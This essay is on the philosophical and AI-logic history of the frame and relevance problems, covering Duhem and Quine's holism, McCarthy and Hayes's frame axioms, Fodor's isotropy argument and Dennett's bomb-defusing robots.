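# Can relevance be bounded in advance? Isotropy, holism and the frame problem

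## Two sources of the problem: holism about evidence and the frame axioms (1951–1980)

The frame problem is a difficulty in reasoning about a world that changes when someone acts in it. It began in 1969 as a technical question in artificial intelligence (AI) about how a programmer can state in logic what an action does without also stating everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers borrowed the name for a wider question, the relevance problem, which is how a reasoner can confine itself to what matters when almost anything might matter. A fact is relevant to a conclusion if taking it into account would change how strongly one should believe the conclusion, or what one should do. The relevance problem has since entered debates about human decision-making and the design of minds and, from 2023, a debate about whether anyone can prove mathematically that an AI system is safe.

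The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a robot that takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard. The robot stores its beliefs as a long list of sentences about such things as the cup's location, the temperature, the date and the colour of the tea-pot, and it must update the list after moving the cup. The temperature and the tea-pot haven't changed, but if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too, even though the order didn't mention it. The robot could check every belief. This would work for a short list but not for one as long as a person's, because the robot would have to repeat the check every time it turned a motor. If it instead revised only its beliefs about the cup and the cupboard, it would miss the change in the spoon's location.

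The spoon example raises three distinct questions. The first is how a mind finds what is relevant at all, the second is how it does so in reasonable time, and the third is whether anyone, robot or designer, can show beforehand that the beliefs the robot never looked at do not matter. A relevance bound is a fixed list of facts outside which nothing counts. A robot might work from such a list and find its spoons quickly for years without anyone being able to certify the list, which means showing in advance that nothing outside it matters.

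### Holism about evidence

Scientists face a version of the robot's difficulty when a prediction fails and they must decide which of their beliefs to give up. In *Physical Theory and Experiment* (1904–5), the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment in physics can never refute a single hypothesis, only a whole group of them.

One of his examples is an experiment by Otto Wiener on polarized light, whose vibrations share one orientation. Franz Neumann had assumed that the vibrations run parallel to the plane of polarization, a reference plane in optics, and many physicists doubted it. Wiener reasoned that if Neumann was right, a suitably polarized beam reflecting off glass at 45 degrees and interfering with the incoming beam should produce alternate dark and light bands parallel to the glass. He ran the experiment, saw no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong.

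Duhem objected that Wiener's prediction depended on much more than Neumann's claim. Wiener had also assumed that light consists of vibrations at right angles to the ray, that their mean kinetic energy measures the light's intensity, and that the light's effect on the coating of a photographic plate indicates this intensity. The assumption about the plate belongs to chemistry as much as to optics. A physicist could have rejected it and kept Neumann's claim without breaking any rule of logic. Henri Poincaré did in fact save the claim by giving up a different assumption. He measured intensity by the mean potential energy of the medium instead of the kinetic energy, and the missing bands then no longer contradicted Neumann.

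Donald Gillies (1995) sets out the logic in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*. Let T be the theory under test, A the auxiliary assumptions and O the predicted observation. T and A together imply O. If O turns out to be false, at least one of T and A is false, but we cannot infer which, and A can include many assumptions.

Gillies adds two cases from astronomy that show how little a failed prediction helps in deciding which belief to revise. Uranus departed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Adams and Leverrier blamed an auxiliary assumption, the number of planets, and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. In 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, with its point of closest approach to the Sun advancing about 41 seconds of arc per century too fast. Leverrier again postulated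 an unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. The anomaly remained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory in 1915. The two discrepancies looked alike, and astronomers could not tell from the numbers whether to revise an auxiliary assumption or Newton's theory.

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1951) extended the idea well beyond physics. He argued that our beliefs about the world, including geography, history, atomic physics, mathematics and logic, face experience "only as a corporate body". This is holism about evidence, the view that we can test a hypothesis only together with the rest of what we believe. When experience conflicts with the whole, we can choose which beliefs to revise. "Any statement can be held true come what may", Quine wrote, if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere, and no statement is safe from revision, not even a law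 of logic. In choosing, we try to disturb the existing system as little as possible and to keep its laws simple. Both aims concern the system as a whole, so we cannot judge how well a revision meets them by inspecting one belief at a time.

This proves less about relevance than it may seem to, because relevance concerns what a person should believe, and Quine's claim is only about what a person could revise while still squaring the rest with experience. Quine himself allows that some experiences would lead us to revise only the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street and closely related beliefs. Duhem, too, thought that what he called good sense, rather than logic, settles many of these cases. As Gillies recounts, the physicist Biot defended the particle theory of light for years by adjusting auxiliary assumptions, then gave it up when Foucault's experiment showed that light travels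 faster in air than in water. Logic did not force him to, but Duhem thought that holding out longer would have been unreasonable.

Scientists do narrow the field, often well, but they do it by good sense, which no one could write down as a rule and check. The two philosophers give reason to doubt that relevance can be bounded by subject matter before the test, for example by counting optics as relevant and chemistry as irrelevant.

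### The frame axioms

The other source is logic-based AI. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy will reach its goal. They wrote result(p, σ, s) for the situation that arises when person p carries out action σ in situation s, and they described actions by axioms about such situations.

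McCarthy and Hayes considered a caller who has a telephone and a phone book, looks up the number of a friend who is at home, and dials it. They could not prove from their premises that the two would end up in conversation. The premises covered how looking up a number changes the caller's knowledge, but did not imply that the caller still has a telephone afterwards or that the friend is still at home. They completed the proof by adding these facts by hand, which they admitted was ad hoc.

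A smaller example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the gap easier to see. It has two actions, painting and moving, and one axiom for the effect of each:

- After Paint(x, c), it is true that Colour(x, c).
- After Move(x, p), it is true that Position(x, p).

Object A is initially red and in the house. The robot paints it blue, then moves it to the garden. Position(A, Garden) follows from the axiom about moving, but Colour(A, Blue) does not follow, although it should. The axioms determine the colour of A just after the painting, but neither specifies how moving affects colour. A deduction must hold in every world that satisfies its premises, and a world in which objects turn green when moved outdoors would satisfy both axioms.

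The repair is to add frame axioms, which state what each action leaves unchanged:

- If Colour(x, c) is true before Move(x, p), it is still true afterwards.
- If Position(x, p) is true before Paint(x, c), it is still true afterwards.

The robot can now complete the proof. Painting makes A blue, and by the frame axiom for moving, A is still blue when it reaches the garden. The robot can also deduce from the frame axiom for painting that A was still in the house between the painting and the move.

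The problem is that the programmer needs so many of these axioms. Two actions and two properties make four pairs; two of the pairs are effects, and the other two need frame axioms. With M actions and N properties there are M × N pairs, and since most actions leave most properties alone, the programmer has to write nearly M × N frame axioms. With 20 actions and 50 properties, if each action changes two properties, that means 960 frame axioms and only 40 axioms for the effects. Adding one more property requires about 20 more frame axioms. A store of common knowledge with 1,000 actions and 10,000 properties would need around ten million.

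McCarthy (1987), in *The Frame Problem Today*, took human performance as evidence that the list must be unnecessary, since people are not conscious of large numbers of such facts and do not recite them when explaining what an action does. The problem's name comes from a remedy McCarthy and Hayes sketched in 1969. They proposed attaching properties to a "frame", by analogy with a coordinate frame in geometry, and describing an action only by the properties it changes, presuming that all the others stay the same.

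McCarthy and Hayes divided intelligence into an epistemological part, which represents the facts from which solutions follow, and a heuristic part, which finds the solutions. The frame problem belongs to the epistemological part. Without the frame axioms, even an infinitely fast computer could not deduce that A is blue, because that conclusion does not follow from the remaining premises.

### The qualification problem

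A frame axiom can also be false. Moving an object normally doesn't change its colour, but it does if the robot moves the object into a pot of paint. Axioms about effects have exceptions too, and there is no obvious end to them. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy asked what must be true before someone can use a rowboat to cross a river. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is nearly useless, and somebody will still think of another. He called this the qualification problem.

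The qualification problem had already come up in the telephone example of 1969, which listed things that could go wrong: a torn page, ink over the number, a misprint, a fault on the line. McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem. He also explained that longer lists do not help because we are "not willing to delimit in advance" the circumstances that may prevent the use of the boat. This is an observation about what people can and will write down, so it does not show that no complete list exists. But a complete list is of little use to a designer who cannot write it.

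Deduction is poorly suited to reasoning with open-ended exceptions. In classical logic, whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that contains them, because a proof from the smaller set is also a proof from the larger one. Logicians call this monotonicity. Someone with a valid proof from true premises therefore need not worry about the facts left out. In everyday reasoning, if we see a boat at the bank, we conclude that we can cross, but we withdraw that conclusion if we learn that the boat leaks. This is nondemonstrative inference, in which the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Scientists reason in the same way when they argue from experimental results to a theory. In such reasoning, an omitted fact can undo the conclusion.

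McCarthy's proposal, circumscription, was a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. The reasoner conjectures that the only things that can prevent the crossing are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. If those facts don't imply a leak or a lack of oars, the reasoner concludes that the boat is usable. McCarthy acknowledged that this conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. Including irrelevant facts does no harm, but omitting a relevant one can make the conclusion wrong, and the rule provides no way to detect the omission.

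McCarthy illustrated the point with the old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. A solver proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, he replies that it doesn't exclude one either, and once bridges are ruled out he proposes a helicopter. We can reject these answers because people who set and solve puzzles agree that a puzzle contains only what its text and common knowledge supply. That convention bounds what is relevant in the puzzle, but it doesn't apply to a real river, where McCarthy treats the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis.

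Some of McCarthy's readers thought that probabilities would solve the problem, since a bridge is merely unlikely. McCarthy answered that people normally picture the crossing without bridges or sea monsters before they even consider such possibilities, let alone assign them probabilities. One can calculate with probabilities only after listing the possible outcomes, and the list did not include a bridge.

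### Two problems under one name

The technical frame problem and the relevance problem are easy to confuse, partly because both came to be called "the frame problem". Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers them only superficially related. He reports that AI researchers such as Drew McDermott and Pat Hayes, the co-author of the 1969 paper, protested against philosophers' use of the term.

Lormand illustrates the technical problem with a lamp. Pressing the switch changes whether the lamp is lit but not who owns it, while selling it changes only the owner. Every designer knows this, but it is hard to express in the logic without a separate axiom for each non-effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians have more or less solved this problem. The dispute of the late 1980s was over whether a logic of action can also settle what is relevant.

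In the relevance problem, the designer does not know in advance which consequences of lifting the cup will matter, because that depends on the task. If a robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now where someone can fill it, but if the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now bare where the cup stood. Fast retrieval does not remove the difficulty. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but somebody first has to realise that bananas and mandolins are relevant to the task.

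A programmer can therefore write "nothing else changes" in one line without being able to show that it is true. For a robot in a closed room with only a few dozen properties to track, inspection may be enough. But when Fodor argued in 1983 that any belief may bear on any other, he was describing a mind whose beliefs range as widely as those in Quine's "corporate body". In that body of beliefs, a fault in the chemistry of a photographic plate can decide a question about light.

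## Fodor's 1983 argument that any belief may bear on any other

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor made this argument in Part IV of *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), a short book on how the mind is organised. Most of the book concerns perception. Fodor held that we see, hear and understand speech using modules, and that the main mark of a module is informational encapsulation, which means that it can draw on only a restricted store of information, however much else the person knows.

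Fodor (1985) points out in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* that if an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you will blink even if you are certain that he would never hurt you, because the reflex has no access to what you know about his character. Perception is more complicated than a reflex but can be just as closed to what you know. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in opposite directions, and they still look unequal after you have measured them. Such a system is fast because it doesn't consult everything the animal knows, and an animal needs to see predators quickly to survive.

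An encapsulated system has a built-in bound on relevance, which is the contents of its own store. In Part IV, Fodor argued that thinking has no such bound. When we decide what to believe, which he called the fixation of belief, we can draw on anything we know.

### The argument in steps

Fodor argued by analogy with science. Adapted slightly from the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), the steps are these:

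1. Scientific confirmation is isotropic and Quinean.
2. The fixation of belief in one person's mind resembles scientific confirmation in both respects.
3. So the fixation of belief is isotropic and Quinean.
4. A process that can consult only a restricted store of information cannot be isotropic or Quinean.
5. So the fixation of belief is not informationally encapsulated.

Confirmation, the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, is isotropic if the facts that bear on the hypothesis may come from anywhere in what we already know. Fodor wrote that in principle "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only we could think of a way to connect the two.

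Confirmation is Quinean if the support for a hypothesis depends on features of the whole system of beliefs. Fodor imagined two astrophysical theories that make the same predictions about algae and about everything else we can think of to test. One may still deserve more belief because it is simpler, or because accepting it would change less of what we already believe, as Quine had suggested. Fodor made a separate argument from simplicity in 2000, but isotropy matters more to whether relevance can be bounded, because it concerns which individual facts can be relevant.

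Fodor argued for isotropy on the grounds that the world is one connected causal system and that we do not know how the connections run. He needed both claims. A clock is also a connected system, but a clockmaker who knows how the wheels engage can tell which of them affect the minute hand and ignore the rest. Scientists do not have that knowledge of the world, so they must be ready to revise their views of what is evidence for what as their theories change.

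The history of science has plenty of examples, including one mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that links solar physics with the theory of evolution. The best-known such case began in 1862, when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated that the Sun had probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years. Darwin's theory seemed to need more time. Thomson had assumed that the Sun's heat came from gravity, and the difficulty disappeared once physicists found that it comes from nuclear reactions, which can sustain it for billions of years. A biologist listing relevant subjects in 1862 could not have included nuclear physics, because nobody knew that atoms had nuclei.

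Fodor thought that people who try to fix in advance what counts as evidence are usually protecting a theory. His example was the phases of Venus. In Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, so we should never see it nearly full. Galileo's telescope showed the complete set of phases. According to some historians, Galileo's Aristotelian opponents answered that only the motions of heavenly bodies could count for or against the Earth-centred theory, which made the phases irrelevant. Fodor compared this with linguists who accept only native speakers' intuitions as evidence about grammar and dismiss psychological experiments on how people process sentences, a practice he called special pleading.

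This is a good case against bounds imposed by decree, but a weaker one against bounds in general. If the Aristotelians had produced a well-tested theory of light on which a planet's appearance through a telescope reveals nothing about its position, their exclusion of the phases would have rested on evidence, and others could have tested it.

### How a fact can look irrelevant and still matter

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how botany might come to constrain astronomy. Suppose astronomers want to know whether the Sun was unusually dim in some past century. Let H be the hypothesis that it was, and suppose that P(H) = 0.5. Biologists then report a fact E, which is that a lake bed contains a thick layer of a certain alga from that century. Nobody knows whether this alga thrives in weak light or in strong light. Exactly one of these two bridging beliefs is true, and they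 are equally likely, whatever the thickness of the layer. The probability that the Sun was dim is as follows:

| | Alga thrives in weak light | Alga thrives in strong light |
|---|---|---|
| Thick layer (E) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Thin layer | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An astronomer who learns only that the layer is thick has to average over the two bridging beliefs:

P(H given E) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The probability has not changed, so E looks irrelevant. But if a laboratory then finds that the alga thrives in weak light, the thick layer raises the probability of a dim Sun to 0.9, and if it finds the opposite, the layer lowers the probability to 0.1.

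The laboratory's finding also looks irrelevant on its own. If thick and thin layers are equally likely, an astronomer who learns only that the alga thrives in weak light averages 0.9 and 0.1, so her probability for H remains 0.5. A reasoner who checked facts one at a time, and kept only those that changed the probability of H, would therefore discard both facts. She would have to check pairs, and 10,000 beliefs form about 50 million of them. If a connection can involve three beliefs, there are also about 167 billion triples.

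In real cases the effects seldom cancel so exactly, and a careful reasoner might notice a small shift. More often, she will not have done the averaging, because it has never occurred to her that pond life could be evidence about the Sun. This second case is closer to what Fodor had in mind when he wrote of thinking of ways to make the two connect.

### The robot that phones Mary

Fodor took the frame problem to be the same difficulty in a machine. In his example, a robot has to phone Mary to find out whether she will be late for dinner. Dialing her number has many consequences: the line is no longer free for incoming calls, the robot's fingers move, the dial tone stops, and something happens in a telephone company's computer. The robot needs to keep track of some of these because it may act on them later, but it can't keep track of them all.

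Suppose a robot has looked up Mary's number and begins to dial. It considers which of its beliefs the dialing might have made false, and one candidate is its belief about her number. So it stops and looks the number up again. When it resumes dialing, the same question arises, and it returns to the directory. The robot will never complete the call unless it can take for granted that some of its beliefs survive some of its actions.

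The robot therefore needs a way to pick out the beliefs that it should review. Fodor made three claims about this, which he regarded as self-evident:

- No fixed set of beliefs is the right one to review after every action. Dialing Mary's number doesn't change it, but asking the telephone company to give her a new one does.
- New beliefs do not arrive with labels that list the old beliefs they affect. People are often surprised by what follows from things they already know.
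- No simple feature marks the beliefs that need review. It isn't how recently the robot acquired them, how general they are, or how closely their meaning is related to the description of the action.

These claims rule out a single list for all actions and some easy ways of compiling one, but they allow a separate list for each kind of action, which is roughly what frame axioms provide. Fodor answered that the right list depends on the circumstances as well as the action, and nobody has a complete inventory of circumstances, as McCarthy found with the rowboat.

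Fodor suggested imagining the robot as a scientist and its action as an experiment. To decide which beliefs to review after seeing the result, the robot would need to know how, in general, to adjust beliefs to evidence. Duhem's physicist was in the same position when he saw no bands on the photographic plate.

Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, point out that the frame problem can be stated from outside the machine or from inside it. McCarthy and Hayes stated it from outside, as the designer's problem of finding the right representation and rules, while Fodor saw it from inside, as the machine's problem of revising its beliefs correctly and efficiently. As with the robot and its spoons, a machine could revise its beliefs well even if its designer could not certify anything.

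By 1983, AI researchers already had a proposal for limiting what a program consults. Marvin Minsky's frames, which share only a name with the frame of McCarthy and Hayes, were packets of knowledge about familiar kinds of thing or situation, such as a room or a birthday party. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's scripts were similar packets for familiar sequences of events. In the restaurant script, the customer sits down, orders, eats and pays. A program that recognises the situation calls up the packet and works with its contents, so the packet limits what the program treats as relevant.

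Fodor thought the progress was an illusion, a case of "confusing a notation with a theory". One reason was that the programmer decides what goes into each frame, and nothing in the idea of a frame prevents any two facts from sharing one. If someone discovered which facts are relevant to what, we could write that down in frames, but we could write down any mistaken view the same way.

His other reason was that frames refer to one another. The frame for Socrates may include the instruction "see Plato", and in a large system a program could get from any frame to any other by following such references. If every frame refers to ten others, five steps can lead to 100,000 frames. The program therefore has to decide which references to follow and how far, which again raises the question of what is relevant.

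In the précis, Fodor dismissed scripts, frames and special-purpose heuristics as "jumped-up habits". That is unfair to them as tools, because a restaurant script can work well in restaurants, but only if nothing important happens there that the programmer left out, such as a fire. The programmer cannot tell from the script whether it leaves out anything important.

### What follows if any fact might matter

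Clark Glymour (1985), in *Fodor's Holism*, a commentary published with the précis, complained that he could not tell what Fodor meant by "cans" and "possibles". Fodor sometimes seemed to him to think that, before accepting a conclusion, we compare it with every other belief we hold, or look for evidence in every possible domain. Glymour replied that of course we do neither. He suspected that philosophers attracted to holism make interesting but plainly false claims and fail to separate them from duller claims that might be true.

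At least four claims need separating here:

- **Each fact could matter.** For every fact, there is some way the world's connections might run on which that fact bears on the hypothesis.
- **All facts matter at once.**
- **No finite list is enough.** Whatever list we draw up, some fact outside it does matter.
- **No list can be certified.** Whatever list we draw up, we cannot show in advance that everything outside it is irrelevant.

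Isotropy is the claim that each fact could matter, and it does not entail any of the other three. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one prize, each ticket could win, but they cannot all win. A list of just one ticket would include the winner if it was the right ticket, but before the draw nobody can guarantee that a list includes the winner unless it contains every ticket.

Whether anyone can certify a list depends on what they know about the lottery. If someone saw the organisers leave tickets 501 to 1,000 out of the drum, she can certify a list of the first 500. Fodor therefore needs a premise about ignorance, in addition to isotropy, to show that no list can be certified. The premise is that, for each fact we leave off a list, what we know when we draw up the list doesn't rule out the world being connected in a way that makes that fact matter.

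In symbols, let R(f, w) mean that fact f bears on the hypothesis if the world's connections are arranged in way w, and let K be the set of arrangements that our present knowledge does not exclude. Then:

- Isotropy: for every f there is some w such that R(f, w).
- L is a certified list: for every w in K and every f outside L, R(f, w) is false.
- The added premise: for every f outside L there is some w in K such that R(f, w).

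If L leaves anything out, the added premise contradicts the claim that L is certified. The premise is stronger than necessary, since one open possibility outside L is enough to prevent certification. Isotropy differs from the added premise because it allows w to be any arrangement, including ones we have already excluded.

Fodor did assert something like this premise when he said that we do not know how the connections are arranged, but he wrote as if our ignorance had no limits, when it does have some. If the theory of relativity is right, nothing travels faster than light, so an event happening now on a distant star cannot affect this room during the next hour. That is a relevance bound on causes, and we can certify it to the extent that we can rely on relativity. The bound is not much use, because it excludes nothing within a light-hour of us, a distance that reaches beyond Jupiter. Still,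 it shows that the premise about ignorance can be false of particular facts, and that whether it holds depends on how much we know about the subject.

Settling for a high probability instead of a certificate would still require knowing the range of possibilities. We can calculate that a list of 990 tickets from a lottery of 1,000 has a 99 per cent chance of including the winner only because we know how many tickets there are and that the draw is fair. A biologist in 1862 had no such count of the discoveries in physics that might later bear on evolution.

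Dietrich and Fields argue that we do not store most of our beliefs but generate them when we need them, so listing everything in a person's finite memory would not give a complete list of her beliefs. You believe that it is dark inside your liver and that there are no horses on the Moon, but you probably had no record of either belief before reading this sentence. Even a complete list of someone's beliefs would omit the facts that she has yet to discover.

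Fodor's conclusion that thought is unencapsulated does not require all facts to matter at once, which would make thinking hopelessly slow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on work by the philosopher Richard Samuels, explains that a system can have access to a whole database without searching all of it. Similarly, someone with a library card can borrow any book in the library but may read only a few.

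### Is thinking like science?

The step from science to individual minds is an analogy, and it is the weakest part of the argument. In the précis, Fodor described scientific discovery as thinking "writ large" but called both deeply mysterious.

Glymour doubted that even science is as holistic as Fodor claimed. He wrote that astrophysicists never cite botanical facts "except out of whimsy", and he challenged Fodor to find a twentieth-century paper in which anyone sane worried about whether astrophysics and botany are consistent. The work of the astronomer A. E. Douglass comes close to meeting this challenge. In the early 1900s he began measuring tree rings in the hope that they would contain a record of the sunspot cycle. He relied on a bridging belief, that solar activity affects the weather and therefore tree growth, and this connection proved hard to establish.

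Glymour's account of science is more useful than his dare. He thought we start with general strategies for forming beliefs and learn to apply them within separate subjects, and that we then isolate most of these subjects from most of the others. This lets scientists keep science as a whole consistent without checking all of it. Psychoanalysis cannot contradict physics if the two have no terms in common. Scientists need to check a new theory of fundamental particles against quantum theory but not separately against pharmacology, because it affects pharmacology only through quantum theory. They can often judge simplicity within a single subject too, because a change in astrophysics does not make botany more complicated unless it forces a new conclusion about plants.

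This partly explains how scientists find what is relevant without searching everything, although Glymour admits that he has "no idea" how we learn to do it. It helps less with certification. He accepts that the barriers between subjects can give way, and that scientists sometimes find conflicts between subjects as remote as astrophysics and evolution and revise their theories as a result. The barriers summarise what scientists have learned so far about which subjects affect which, so they are only as reliable as that knowledge.

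Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, objects to the comparison between science and individual thought. Science is public and social, relies on books, records and diagrams, and changes over months, years and sometimes centuries, whereas a person's thoughts are private, often have no outside support, and take seconds or minutes. He argues that we have no reason to suppose that one unaided mind can do what science does. If he is right, we can't infer that thought is isotropic from the fact that science is. He grants that the problem remains, but thinks it becomes "a bit more tractable".

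Fodor can reasonably reply that thought does not have to be as wide-ranging as science to be unencapsulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point, and adds that it is hard to deny that thinking is global to some degree. In the example of Mary's dinner, anyone waiting for her who hears on the radio about a burst water main, a football match or a strike at her son's school may see at once that she could be late. Even without the analogy with science, we can see that no list of topics drawn up beforehand would have included all these different subjects.

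Carruthers's objection also does not affect whether a relevance bound can be certified. Someone trying to certify one can take months, consult books and colleagues, and run experiments, rather than relying on a few seconds of private thought. This is scientific work, so whatever is true of scientific confirmation applies to it directly.

Dietrich and Fields object that Fodor described an ideal of rationality that no computer could meet. They take an isotropic system to be one that considers a non-arbitrary sample of all the relevant evidence, which is close to how Fodor put it in 1987. But we can rarely tell in advance what is relevant. They note that biologists around 1900 at first took Mendel's work on heredity for a rival to Darwin's theory, and that few people would have expected the structure of the solar system to help explain the atom. So to confirm one hypothesis, a computer would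 have to either consider every fact in the universe, which is impossible, or leave some out. They argue that any method of leaving facts out might discard something relevant, in which case the system would be encapsulated.

They conclude that nothing could be isotropic in Fodor's sense. They argue that a computer could not be, and that a brain could not be either, because a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. Since they think the mind is a computer, they reject Fodor's account of it.

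In the 1983 book, Fodor said only that relevant facts may come from anywhere. The argument works if isotropy means something stronger, that a system never misses anything relevant. But a system can overlook a fact without being encapsulated, because the précis defines a module by a relatively rigid and permanent limit on the information it can reach. If you forget on Tuesday that Mary's son is at school and remember it on Wednesday, the structure of your mind did not put the fact out of reach.

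Dietrich and Fields disagree with Fodor about minds, but their whole argument depends on a claim he shares, that we cannot tell beforehand what is irrelevant. They overstate this claim, saying first that we can rarely tell and later that there is no way to tell. Their examples are problems that were at the edge of knowledge, such as how to cure AIDS. The claim would be harder to defend for a robot in a closed room.

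Dietrich and Fields propose replacing isotropy with a "quasi-isotropic" mechanism, which an ordinary computer could run. It would consider the obviously relevant beliefs, and sometimes it would also compare the hypothesis with other beliefs almost indiscriminately, guided by slight similarities such as a shared word or grammatical form. It might connect the alga with the Sun because sentences about both contain the word "light", though it would be less likely to connect a burst water main with dinner. They claim only that such a mechanism would confirm novel hypotheses "some interesting percentage of the time".

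## The dispute of the late 1980s: can a logic of action settle what is relevant?

Fodor's telephoning robot had to decide which of its beliefs to review after dialing a number. Over the next few years, philosophers and AI researchers argued about whether this was the same problem McCarthy and Hayes had described in 1969, and whether a better logic of action would solve it.

### Three robots and a bomb

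The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), imagined a robot called R1 that has to rescue its spare battery from a room where a time bomb is about to go off. The battery is on a wagon. R1 works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery out too, and it does so. The bomb is also on the wagon. R1 has a record of this but never infers that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb out too.

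The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just as R1D1 begins to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels.

Their next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

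Labelling fails because R2D1 has to derive each implication before judging its relevance, so it does all of R1D1's work and the judging as well. Dennett borrows an argument from Marvin Minsky to show that relevance axioms would not help a purely deductive system either, because adding an axiom never removes a conclusion. If a programmer adds an axiom implying that the colour of the walls doesn't matter, the robot can still prove that the walls keep their colour, and it can now also prove that this is irrelevant.

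A robot therefore needs a way to ignore most of its knowledge without examining it first, and better evidence would not provide one. Dennett supposes that R1D1 knows the probability of every effect of pulling the wagon: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 still has to pick out the fact about the bomb from all the others before time runs out.

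Dennett wants a robot's expectations to be reliable but accepts that they won't be foolproof, since people who carefully plan how to move a piano still run into obstacles they could have foreseen. His first robot, R1, doesn't find the relevant fact, and its successors don't find it in time. A fourth robot that usually noticed the bomb soon enough would meet his standard, even if nobody could show beforehand that everything it ignored was harmless.

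### The replies from AI

In 1987 Zenon Pylyshyn published *The Robot's Dilemma*, a collection in which Dennett, Fodor, Hayes and McDermott wrote about the frame problem. Hayes wrote that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas", and complained that philosophers had taken over the name of a narrower problem.

Dennett had already apologised for appropriating the term "frame problem". He reported that Hayes called the broader problem "the whole pudding". He thought that if every solution to the narrow problem moves a deeper difficulty to another part of the broad one, the name should go to that elusive difficulty.

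In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy (1985) agreed with most of Dennett's essay but wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem, which he and McDermott considered essentially solved. He recommended McDermott's term, "the prediction problem", for the wider one.

McDermott also had an answer to the worry that a robot would spend all its time checking its beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most logic-based AI programs used some version of what he called the "sleeping dog" strategy, updating the facts that have changed and leaving the rest alone. An early example was STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. Each action in STRIPS has a list of facts to add and a list to delete. If the robot takes the cup out of the cupboard, the program deletes "the cup is in the cupboard" and adds "the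 cup is in the robot's hand". It makes only these two changes, however many facts it stores.

This handles the time but not the spoon in the cup. The spoon is not on the action's lists, so the robot still records it as being in the cupboard. One defence of the strategy is that the robot's goal did not directly involve a spoon, and McDermott added that people overlook consequences too, as novice chess players often do. But when the robot needs to stir the tea, it will look for the spoon in the wrong place.

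Dennett raised the same objection with the example of making a midnight snack. If a robot carries a plate to the table and updates only the facts mentioned in its definition of carrying, it will believe that the turkey on the plate is still in the kitchen. A programmer can patch the definition, but Dennett expected each patch to create new problems. The sleeping dog strategy is fast because the programmer decides in advance which facts an action changes, so the strategy can be no better than those decisions.

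### Hamlet's problem and the fridgeon

Fodor's chapter in *The Robot's Dilemma* is about what justifies leaving a belief unrevised. A robot can't safely assume that the rest of the world is unchanged until it knows that it has revised every belief its action made false. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

A timer that made the robot act after one second of thought would let it act before the bomb went off, and it might have noticed the bomb by then. But a timer gives no reason to believe that the facts the robot didn't reach are harmless. Fodor was asking for that reason, so Hamlet's problem is partly a demand for a bound that the robot itself must certify.

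Fodor also attacked the assumption that most things stay the same when somebody acts. Setting off a bomb is an obvious exception, but his main point was about how we count changes. He defined a particle as a *fridgeon* at a given time if and only if his fridge is switched on at that time. When he switches the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so this small action changes an astronomical number of things.

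The share of facts that an action changes depends on which properties are recorded, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a robot records the colour and position of 100 objects in a kitchen, and whether the fridge is on. That makes 201 facts, and switching the fridge off changes one of them. Now suppose the robot also records, for each object in the same kitchen, whether it is a fridgeon. The same action then changes 101 facts out of 301. If the robot also records whether each object is within a mile of the fridge while it is running, the action changes 201 facts out of 401, which is more than half.

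A logician can handle fridgeons with the single axiom that every particle is a fridgeon exactly when the fridge is on, and Murray Shanahan pointed out in 1997 that one can represent the effect concisely. But the axiom does not explain why we should count colours and positions, but not fridgeons, when we claim that most things stay the same.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with a puzzle about induction that Nelson Goodman posed in 1954. He invented the word *grue*, which applies to green things before some future time t and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. If these past cases support the conclusion that all emeralds are green, they seem to support equally the conclusion that all emeralds are grue, which implies that emeralds will be blue after t.

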